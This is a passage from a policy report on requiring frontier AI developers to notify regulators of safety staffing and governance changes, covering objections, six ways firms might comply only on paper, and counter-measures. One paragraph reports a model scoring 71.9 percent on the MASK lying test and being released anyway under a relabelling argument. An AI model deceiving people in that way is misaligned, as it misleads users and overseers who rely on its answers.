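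Having developers report to an industry body instead of a government agency might reduce the problem of expertise. Lawfare describes proposals for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with a right of appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Its staff might be better than civil servants at telling a sensible reorganisation from a harmful one. But they might also be more inclined to accept a developer's explanation, and industry capture is one of the main criticisms of such bodies.

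### Delay and paperwork

AI developers change much faster than airlines or nuclear operators. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to Palazzolo of The Information. A company growing that fast has to keep changing its reporting lines, and many of the changes will improve safety. If it had to prepare a safety analysis for each one, it might delay merging two weak teams into a strong one or replacing an unsuitable manager.

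This is a strong objection to applying the nuclear rule to every team. It is much weaker against requiring a notice 10 days after a change in one of five posts, because the notice might take an hour to write and delays nothing. Most of the effort would otherwise go into deciding whether a change counted, and a list of posts settles that.

Even a notice that is easy to file could discourage a good reorganisation if the change would look bad when reported. "The preparedness team no longer exists" sounds alarming, even if specialists are still doing all the work. A short space for the company's explanation would help. OpenAI gave its reasons for dividing preparedness work only after the press had described the team as disbanded, and a notice would have let it give them first.

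### Privacy and trade secrets

Someone may leave a safety post for a reason she wants to keep private, such as illness, a family problem or a dispute. Naming her in a public filing invites speculation about that reason. Organisation charts can also be commercially valuable, because a growing team shows competitors what a company is working on. Details about security staff could help an attacker.

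A confidential notice about the post instead of the person avoids most of these harms. A regulator usually needs to know that the post is vacant, when it became vacant, and who is doing the work. The law itself has to make these notices confidential, because public records requests could otherwise expose them.

The reason for a departure is harder to handle, because it may be the part a regulator can most easily act on. Under Item 5.02, a company must describe the circumstances if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, but for an officer it must report only the departure and its date. US brokerage firms must state why a registered broker left, and some brokers have sued their former employers for defamation over the reasons given.

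A safer design would leave the reason out of the company's notice and let the departing officer write to the regulator herself. The Item 5.02 rules already let a director who resigns over a disagreement respond to the company's account. But some officers would choose not to write, so the regulator would still miss some of the most important cases.

### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a duty to assess and report how online services might expose children to harmful content. The First Amendment applied even though those reports would have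 gone to the state confidentially, so a duty on AI developers to give confidential notice could also be challenged.

The best reply is to require developers to report only facts. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), US courts have been more lenient towards rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A notice that a post has been vacant since March 3 would state such a fact. A duty to say whether the vacancy has made a model more dangerous would require an opinion on a disputed subject, and would look much more like the duties the appeals court rejected. *Zauderer* concerned advertising, though, and courts disagree about how far it extends, so even a factual notice carries some legal risk.

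The distinction favours a duty to notify over a duty to publish a reassessment. A law could still require the company to redo its assessment internally, but the company's First Amendment argument would become stronger the more of its conclusions it had to file.

### Whether the EU Code can go beyond the AI Act

European critics could object that lawmakers chose in Article 55 which events companies must report, and that a voluntary code should not add departures or reorganisations to the list.

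The Act weakens this objection. Article 56 calls for codes to cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including procedures for managing systemic risk and documenting that work. A notice that the monitoring post is vacant is about as much a part of those procedures as the existing commitment to send the AI Office every new framework. A company that disagreed could also decline to sign the code.

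The objection does hold against a power to block appointments or a separate fine for late notices, because either would require amending the Act.

### Headcount as a measure of safety

Anthropic's automated red-teaming suggests that a company could cut its testing staff and run better tests. A rule based on staff numbers would then penalise a developer for adopting better methods, and might lead it to keep employees mainly to avoid filing a notice.

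This objection rules out a simple headcount trigger. The nuclear rule offers a better model because it covers all kinds of resources and compares them with what the operator needs to do. A developer could list the functions its safety case relies on, such as completing a set of tests before each release or investigating a suspicious account within a day. It would report when it could no longer perform one, whatever the cause. Under such a rule, the developer would not have to report replacing 18 testers with reliable software, but it might have to report losing the two people who could tell whether the software was working.

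Small losses could still add up unnoticed. The SEC's rules on cyberattacks address a similar problem by requiring companies to consider whether a series of related incidents is material as a whole, even if no single one is. A duty for AI developers could likewise count losses over six or 12 months. The SEC also declined to set a numerical threshold for cyberattacks, since an incident can be material for reasons that numbers don't capture. Having no threshold avoids arbitrary cut-offs but leaves more to the company's judgement.

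### Where the comparison with AI fails

Airlines, banks and nuclear operators all need a licence or similar permission, so their regulators can respond to a worrying report by restricting the business. No regulator licenses frontier developers in that way, and even New York's disclosure statement requirement includes no express power to suspend a model. The kind of notice that might ground an airline would often lead only to written questions if it came from an AI developer.

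Posts at frontier AI developers are also less standardized. A chief pilot does much the same job at every airline, and the FAA can judge whether a candidate is qualified. Anthropic, by contrast, relies on one officer for work that OpenAI spreads widely. A law covering such posts would have to describe their functions and require each company to say who performs them.

Nuclear operators can set a staffing baseline because they know in detail what tasks running a reactor requires. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how many people it takes to find a new model's dangerous abilities. A developer would write its own baseline, which would at first be a guess.

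The comparison with Item 5.02 fails because the rule serves investors, who want to know about the people who most affect a company's profits. Pay identifies those people reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to who can stop an unsafe release.

### Designs that answer the objections

| Design | Objection it answers best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Notice after the event | Interference and delay | Informal pressure; the change may already have done harm |
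| Confidential filing | Privacy and trade secrets | Compelled speech; the public learns nothing |
| Grading by safety importance | Paperwork; headcount as a poor measure | The company does the grading |
| A short list of posts and powers | Paperwork; disputes over what is material | Gradual losses elsewhere |
| Facts only, no opinion on risk | Compelled speech | The regulator must work out what the facts mean |

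These designs work better together. The strongest candidate is a duty to send a short confidential notice within about 10 days whenever someone leaves or takes up a post that the safety framework relies on, or when a person or committee loses the power to delay or block a release. In most respects, this duty would be lighter than the one US airlines already have, though it would cover changes in powers as well as personnel. A graded internal assessment could cover losses of resources, with a notice required only for the most serious ones.

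Prior approval is much harder to justify for AI. It makes most sense where a regulator knows what a good candidate or a safe structure looks like, and that knowledge barely exists yet. Advance notice is easier to justify for one planned change, the removal of a power to block releases, because the company chooses the date and a week's delay would do it little harm.

### The four example changes

If the invented developer had to follow the other industries' rules, change A, the four-month vacancy, would be the easiest for a regulator to learn about. Under the airline rule, the company would have 10 days to report the vacancy and, once a successor arrived, 10 days to report that. Under Item 5.02, it would file only if the executive was one of the best-paid officers or held another listed post. A British bank would report her departure within seven business days. Before the reforms, the bank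 would also have needed an approved stand-in, because the vacancy lasted longer than the 12 weeks of unapproved cover the rule allowed.

Only the nuclear rule fits change B, the fall from 40 testers to 22, well. Under it, the operator would compare the remaining team with its baseline and decide whether the work was still safe. An airline must have "sufficient" qualified staff, but it doesn't have to notify the FAA when ordinary employees leave. Item 5.02 and the banking notices don't cover team size either.

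The airline's notice rule would not cover Change C, the committee's loss of its veto, because nobody has left a listed post. Item 5.02 wouldn't apply either, since the SEC's guidance on removing duties concerns individual officers. A bank would have to send a new statement of responsibilities if the change significantly altered what a senior manager was responsible for. A nuclear operator would have to justify the change beforehand, and would probably grade it as important because it removed a check on dangerous decisions.

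Under the first three regimes, the company could rename the team in change D without telling anyone, and a nuclear operator would give the renaming the lowest grade, if it graded it at all. But if the team moved under the head of product, a bank would have to revise the statements of both the manager who lost the team and the one who gained it, provided both held approved posts and the change was significant. A nuclear operator would have to consider whether the testers could still report bad results freely to someone whose job was to ship the product.

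## Gaming the duty with new titles and redrawn organisation charts

A company that must report changes to certain posts and powers has a reason to keep them in name while the work behind them shrinks. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this, but almost no such duties have existed so far. Employers in other industries have relabelled jobs to avoid much older rules, and AI developers have already disputed which label fits a model.

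### Six ways to comply on paper

| Method | Example | What the company can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Counting product staff as safety staff | It dismisses 15 testers and moves 15 engineers who improve a chatbot's tone into the "safety organisation" | "We have as many safety staff as before" |
| Keeping an officer's title but removing her power | The safety officer stays, but the chief executive may now release a model over her objection | "The post has never been vacant" |
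| Giving one person two conflicting roles | The head of product also becomes the safety officer | "A senior executive is responsible for safety" |
| Renaming a closed team as a merged one | Three of a biosecurity team's 12 members join a "Safety and Quality" group, and the other nine leave | "The team has merged with another" |
| Splitting a large cut | It makes five cuts of 9 percent when only a cut of 10 percent needs a notice | "No cut reached the threshold" |
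| Writing a vague framework | It promises that "appropriate staff review risks before release" | "Our framework is still accurate" |

Developers can also change job titles and merge teams for good reasons. Product engineers sometimes do real safety work, and two small teams may work better as one. OpenAI and the press agreed on most of the facts about its preparedness team but disagreed over whether the company had disbanded it. A regulator who looked only at names and staff totals would also struggle to tell whether a team had been disbanded.

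Some of the six methods are easier for outsiders to spot than others. Anyone who knows who holds each post can see when one person has two conflicting roles, and the EU Code already withholds its presumption of compliance in that case. An officer's loss of power is much harder to see because she keeps her job, her title and perhaps her place on the organisation chart.

### The arithmetic of splitting

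Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and must notify a regulator only when it cuts 10 percent or more of them at once. It makes five cuts, each removing 9 percent of the staff who remain. The share of the original staff left after *n* cuts is 0.91 to the power of *n*, which is about 62 percent after five.

| Cut | Staff left (rounded) | Size of this cut | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 9% | 9.0% |
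| Second | 83 | 9% | 17.2% |
| Third | 75 | 9% | 24.6% |
| Fourth | 69 | 9% | 31.4% |
| Fifth | 62 | 9% | 37.6% |

The company loses almost two-fifths of its safety staff without sending a notice. If the rule instead counted total losses over 12 months, the second cut would trigger a notice, because the total would then exceed 17 percent.

A cumulative rule should count cuts over a rolling 12-month period. If it counts by calendar year, a company can cut 9 percent of its staff in December and another 9 percent in January without the two being added together. The rule should also compare current staff numbers with the highest number in that period, not the number a year ago. Otherwise a company that grew from 60 to 100 people and then fell back to 62 would appear to have gained two.

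A company could still make a 9 percent cut every 13 months and be down to 62 people in a little over four years. The rule could catch this by also counting losses since the company's last notice or, if it has never sent one, since the duty began. The second cut would then trigger a notice however long the company waited between cuts.

The same method works for change B, in which a team of 40 loses three people a month. A rule based on each month's departures alone would not apply until the fifth month, when losing three people from a team of 28 comes to 10.7 percent. A cumulative rule would apply in the second month, when the team had lost six of its 40 members.

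Under US law, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add together those they know a customer has made in one day. It is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. Lawmakers could similarly ban AI developers from dividing a cut to avoid a notice, but the ban would be hard to enforce. The regulator would have to show that the company divided the cut for that purpose, and a company can usually give a separate budget reason for each part.

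A headcount also wouldn't show the loss if a company replaced ten experienced testers with ten new graduates. Nobody has solved the separate problem of how to measure safety capacity or set a minimum for it.

### Why vague frameworks pay

When a reporting duty applies only to changes in a document, a company that told the public more has more to report and more ways to break the law. For example, if a safety committee loses its veto, a company that described the veto in its framework has to amend the text or risk a breach, while one that promised only "appropriate" review has nothing to amend.

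A company that starts with a detailed framework can also escape the duty by rewriting the framework once. If it replaces "the committee must approve" with "senior staff consider", it has to publish and justify that change, but it can then reorganise the committee as often as it likes without another amendment. Regulators should therefore look most closely at amendments that remove detail, even if the company describes them as simplification.

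Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". His summary omits the ten subjects the plan must cover, but he is right that the company chooses how much to promise on each.

Critics say Anthropic has already made use of this freedom. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher contrasts its detailed but voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy with the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53. She calls the legal document "significantly thinner" and says it defines risk tiers without binding the company to particular safeguards. She draws on the Midas Project's own tracking of safety policies, so her account gives a campaigner's side of the argument. Anthropic says much of the compliance framework came from practices it had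 followed for years.

Having two documents isn't necessarily evasion. A company may promise more if a missed promise doesn't lead to a lawsuit, and the public then learns more than the law requires. Looser promises can also be defensible. Williams and Freund, writing about the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

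Their argument is persuasive for promises about future models, whose dangers nobody can predict well, but much weaker for facts about the present organisation. A company knows whether its committee can block a release, and it gives up little flexibility by saying so.

Lawmakers could remove most of the incentive to write vaguely by requiring every framework to answer the same few questions, such as who can block a release, who can overrule them, and who decides when testing is finished. A substantive change would then make at least one answer false. New York's requirement to describe governance "in detail" helps somewhat, but it doesn't list the questions, and a company might still answer all three with "executive leadership". To prevent this, the law would have to require companies to name a post or committee.

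### Evidence that employers relabel jobs

The best evidence of gaming through job titles comes from US overtime pay. Employers generally have to pay extra for work beyond 40 hours a week, but managers are exempt if they earn a fixed salary of at least a set amount, which was $455 a week from 2004 until 2020. An employer could save money by calling a receptionist a manager and paying her a salary of $455 a week.

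In *Too Many Managers*, Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023) looked for signs of this in online job advertisements. In a fuller version of the study, Cohen and colleagues analysed 450,025 advertisements from 2010 to 2018 for jobs paying within $50 of the threshold. Salaried jobs with a managerial title made up 1.4 percent of the advertisements just below the threshold and 6.9 percent of those at or just above it. The titles included "Director of First Impressions", for a front desk assistant, and "Assistant Bingo Manager".

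That comparison exaggerates the effect, because better-paid jobs are more likely to be managerial. After controlling for pay, education, experience, year and firm, the researchers found a rise of about 80 percent at the threshold. In a 2021 draft, Cohen and colleagues reported 89 percent from a much larger sample of about 2.8 million advertisements. A near doubling is therefore a safer summary than a fivefold increase.

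Several checks suggest that the overtime rule caused the jump. The researchers found no similar jump at $405 or $505, among hourly jobs (which the exemption doesn't cover), or in states with their own thresholds. Firms that advertised more of these jobs were also more likely to face later enforcement by the Department of Labor. But the study covers advertisements, not what people did at work, so it can't show that any particular "manager" had no managerial duties.

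The most important finding for AI is that the relabelling happened even though a job title doesn't decide who is exempt. The Department of Labor has made clear that an employee's main duties must really be managerial, as the National Law Review notes. But outsiders can seldom check those duties and often see only the title. At Family Dollar, a discount chain, nobody compared the title with the work until employees sued. A court awarded $35 million to 1,424 store managers who said they spent most of their time on tasks such as stocking shelves and cleaning.

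The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. Cohen and colleagues estimate that an employer saved about 13.5 percent in pay for each such manager every year, whereas a short notice to a regulator costs almost nothing. A developer would have a strong reason to avoid the notice only if it expected trouble to follow. A regulator could also question every frontier developer individually, whereas no labour inspector can check hundreds of thousands of job advertisements one by one. But the researchers also found that relabelling was more common where state law protected workers less, and that finding does carry over. AI developers might similarly game the duty more often where penalties are small and nobody checks.

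Cohen and colleagues cite related evidence from finance, though it concerns numerical thresholds rather than titles. Li, Liu and Wu found that managers at some firms structured acquisitions to stay under a 20 percent limit and avoid a shareholder vote. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that firms paid out more to shareholders when disclosure rules depended on the value of their publicly held shares. Similar evidence from aviation would be hard to gather, because each airline has only one director of safety.

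AI developers have not faced a test like the overtime rule, but Gallagher describes two disputes about how to label a model. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. In February 2026 Google released an improved "Deep Think" mode and told Gallagher that it ran on an older model, so the older safety evaluations applied. Google also said further tests had confirmed the mode was safe. A week later it released a new model, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on that one. Neither case involved staff, and Google's explanation may be correct, but both show that whether a safety requirement applies can depend on how the company labels its model.

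### Counter-measures and their weak points

**Function and authority.** A law can define its trigger by what people do and decide, whatever their titles. It might require a notice when anyone loses the power to delay or block a release, when someone else gains the power to overrule them, or when the power to delay or block passes to a person who also runs research or product development. This addresses empty titles and conflicting roles. But as with the overtime rule, the company knows who really decides, while the regulator mostly sees job descriptions. A company could also let a committee keep its veto but give it the test results only after the launch. The regulator should therefore ask for facts that are hard to misrepresent, such as the dates of each committee decision and of the release.

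Every six months, a senior executive could sign a statement that the company can still do certain named tasks, such as finishing its biological tests before each planned release. Counting 15 new "safety staff" wouldn't help if they can't run the tests. The statement would also cover a decline that resulted from splitting or followed a team's renaming.

Such statements can become routine, with each manager signing because the manager below has signed. The executive who signs may also owe her job to the people who want the release. Attaching records, such as the start and finish dates of the last five test runs, would help. Requiring records of past events is also safer under the First Amendment than requiring opinions about future risk. A harder problem is that companies may protect the named tasks and neglect the rest, so the list of tasks needs regular revision.

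An outside reviewer can interview staff, read minutes and ask when the safety committee last delayed a release. The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) has a usable test of independence, which requires that the reviewer have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and be free from its control when reaching conclusions. A reviewer who gets most of her income from the company would probably fail this test.

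A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't. Gallagher points out that a company with an undemanding framework will probably pass such an audit. She would like a separate body to write the standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes US accounting rules under SEC supervision. Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength while the technology is changing so fast. An auditor can avoid much of that disagreement by checking the facts in a notice, such as who can block a release, without judging whether the arrangement is a good one.

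Protected reports from staff could help expose empty titles, because employees often know a title is empty long before a reviewer does. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If an executive had signed a statement vouching for tests that nobody ran, employees would have a clear breach to report.

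Some staff will not report even with legal protection. The *Code of Practice* suggests anonymous surveys as one sign of whether people feel able to raise concerns. An outside reviewer could run such a survey and ask whether managers had cut any test short, but in a team of 22, a detailed answer may reveal who wrote it.

These measures partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Employees can use a definition based on authority to decide what to report, and a reviewer can check the signed statement. If a legislature could add only one of them to a duty to notify, the definition would be the best choice, because without it a company could remove an officer's powers and truthfully report that nothing had changed.

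### The opposite error

A drafter who tried to block every form of evasion might require developers to report every change to a safety team. If ten developers each made 50 such changes a year, and two of each 50 weakened safety, the regulator would receive 500 notices, only 20 of them about changes that weakened safety. A small office might read them all at first, but it would probably read less carefully after a few hundred harmless ones.

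A flood of notices would also give companies another way to hide a change. A company could report that its committee had become advisory in the same week as it reported 12 new team names and a change of office. It would have complied fully, but the regulator might miss the important change. Heavy penalties make this worse by encouraging companies to report when in doubt. US banks, which risk penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, file millions of reports a year, some of them mainly to protect themselves.

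Sorting changes into two groups would keep the number of notices manageable. The company would promptly notify the regulator only of changes in key posts and release powers, and of cumulative staff losses above the threshold. It would list other reorganisations in its six-monthly statement, with one line for each. The regulator could consult the list if something went wrong, but wouldn't have to react to each item.

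The consequences of a notice also affect how many companies try to avoid sending one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result (Gallagher quotes him on both points). If a notice about a staff change automatically stopped a release, managers would feel the same pressure to decide that the change didn't require one. They would have less reason to hide the change if a notice led only to questions.

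### Changes C and D

Nobody leaves in either change C or change D, so a headcount would show no difference between them. An organisation chart could mislead, because it would make change D look like the bigger reorganisation when it may matter much less. In change C the committee keeps its members and its place on the chart, while in change D the team gets a new name and a new reporting line to the head of product.

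Under a trigger based on authority, change C requires prompt notice because the committee can no longer block a release. In the notice, the company would state who could stop a release before the change, who can do so now, and when the change took effect. It might add that the committee was slow and that one accountable executive will decide better, which could be true. The change would not need the regulator's approval.

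The company might try to avoid the notice by keeping the veto and adding the words "unless the chief executive decides otherwise". That change would still require a notice, because it would give the chief executive the power to overrule the committee. The company might instead leave the rules alone and stop calling meetings. This would not trigger a notice at first, but the next six-monthly statement would have to give the dates of the committee's decisions, which would show that it had made none.

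In change D, the team's new name goes on the six-monthly list. The new reporting line goes there too if the head of testing still decides when a test is finished and can take bad results straight to the board. If the head of product can now end a test early, the company has to send a prompt notice, because the head of testing has lost the power to delay a release by insisting on finishing a test.

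The hardest version of change D lies between these two. The head of testing keeps her formal authority, but the head of product sets her bonus, and she gradually stops insisting on long tests. No transfer of power happened on a particular date, so no notice is due. The records attached to the signed statement might show that tests were getting shorter, but better tools could also explain that. The regulator would probably need someone on the team to explain why the tests got shorter.
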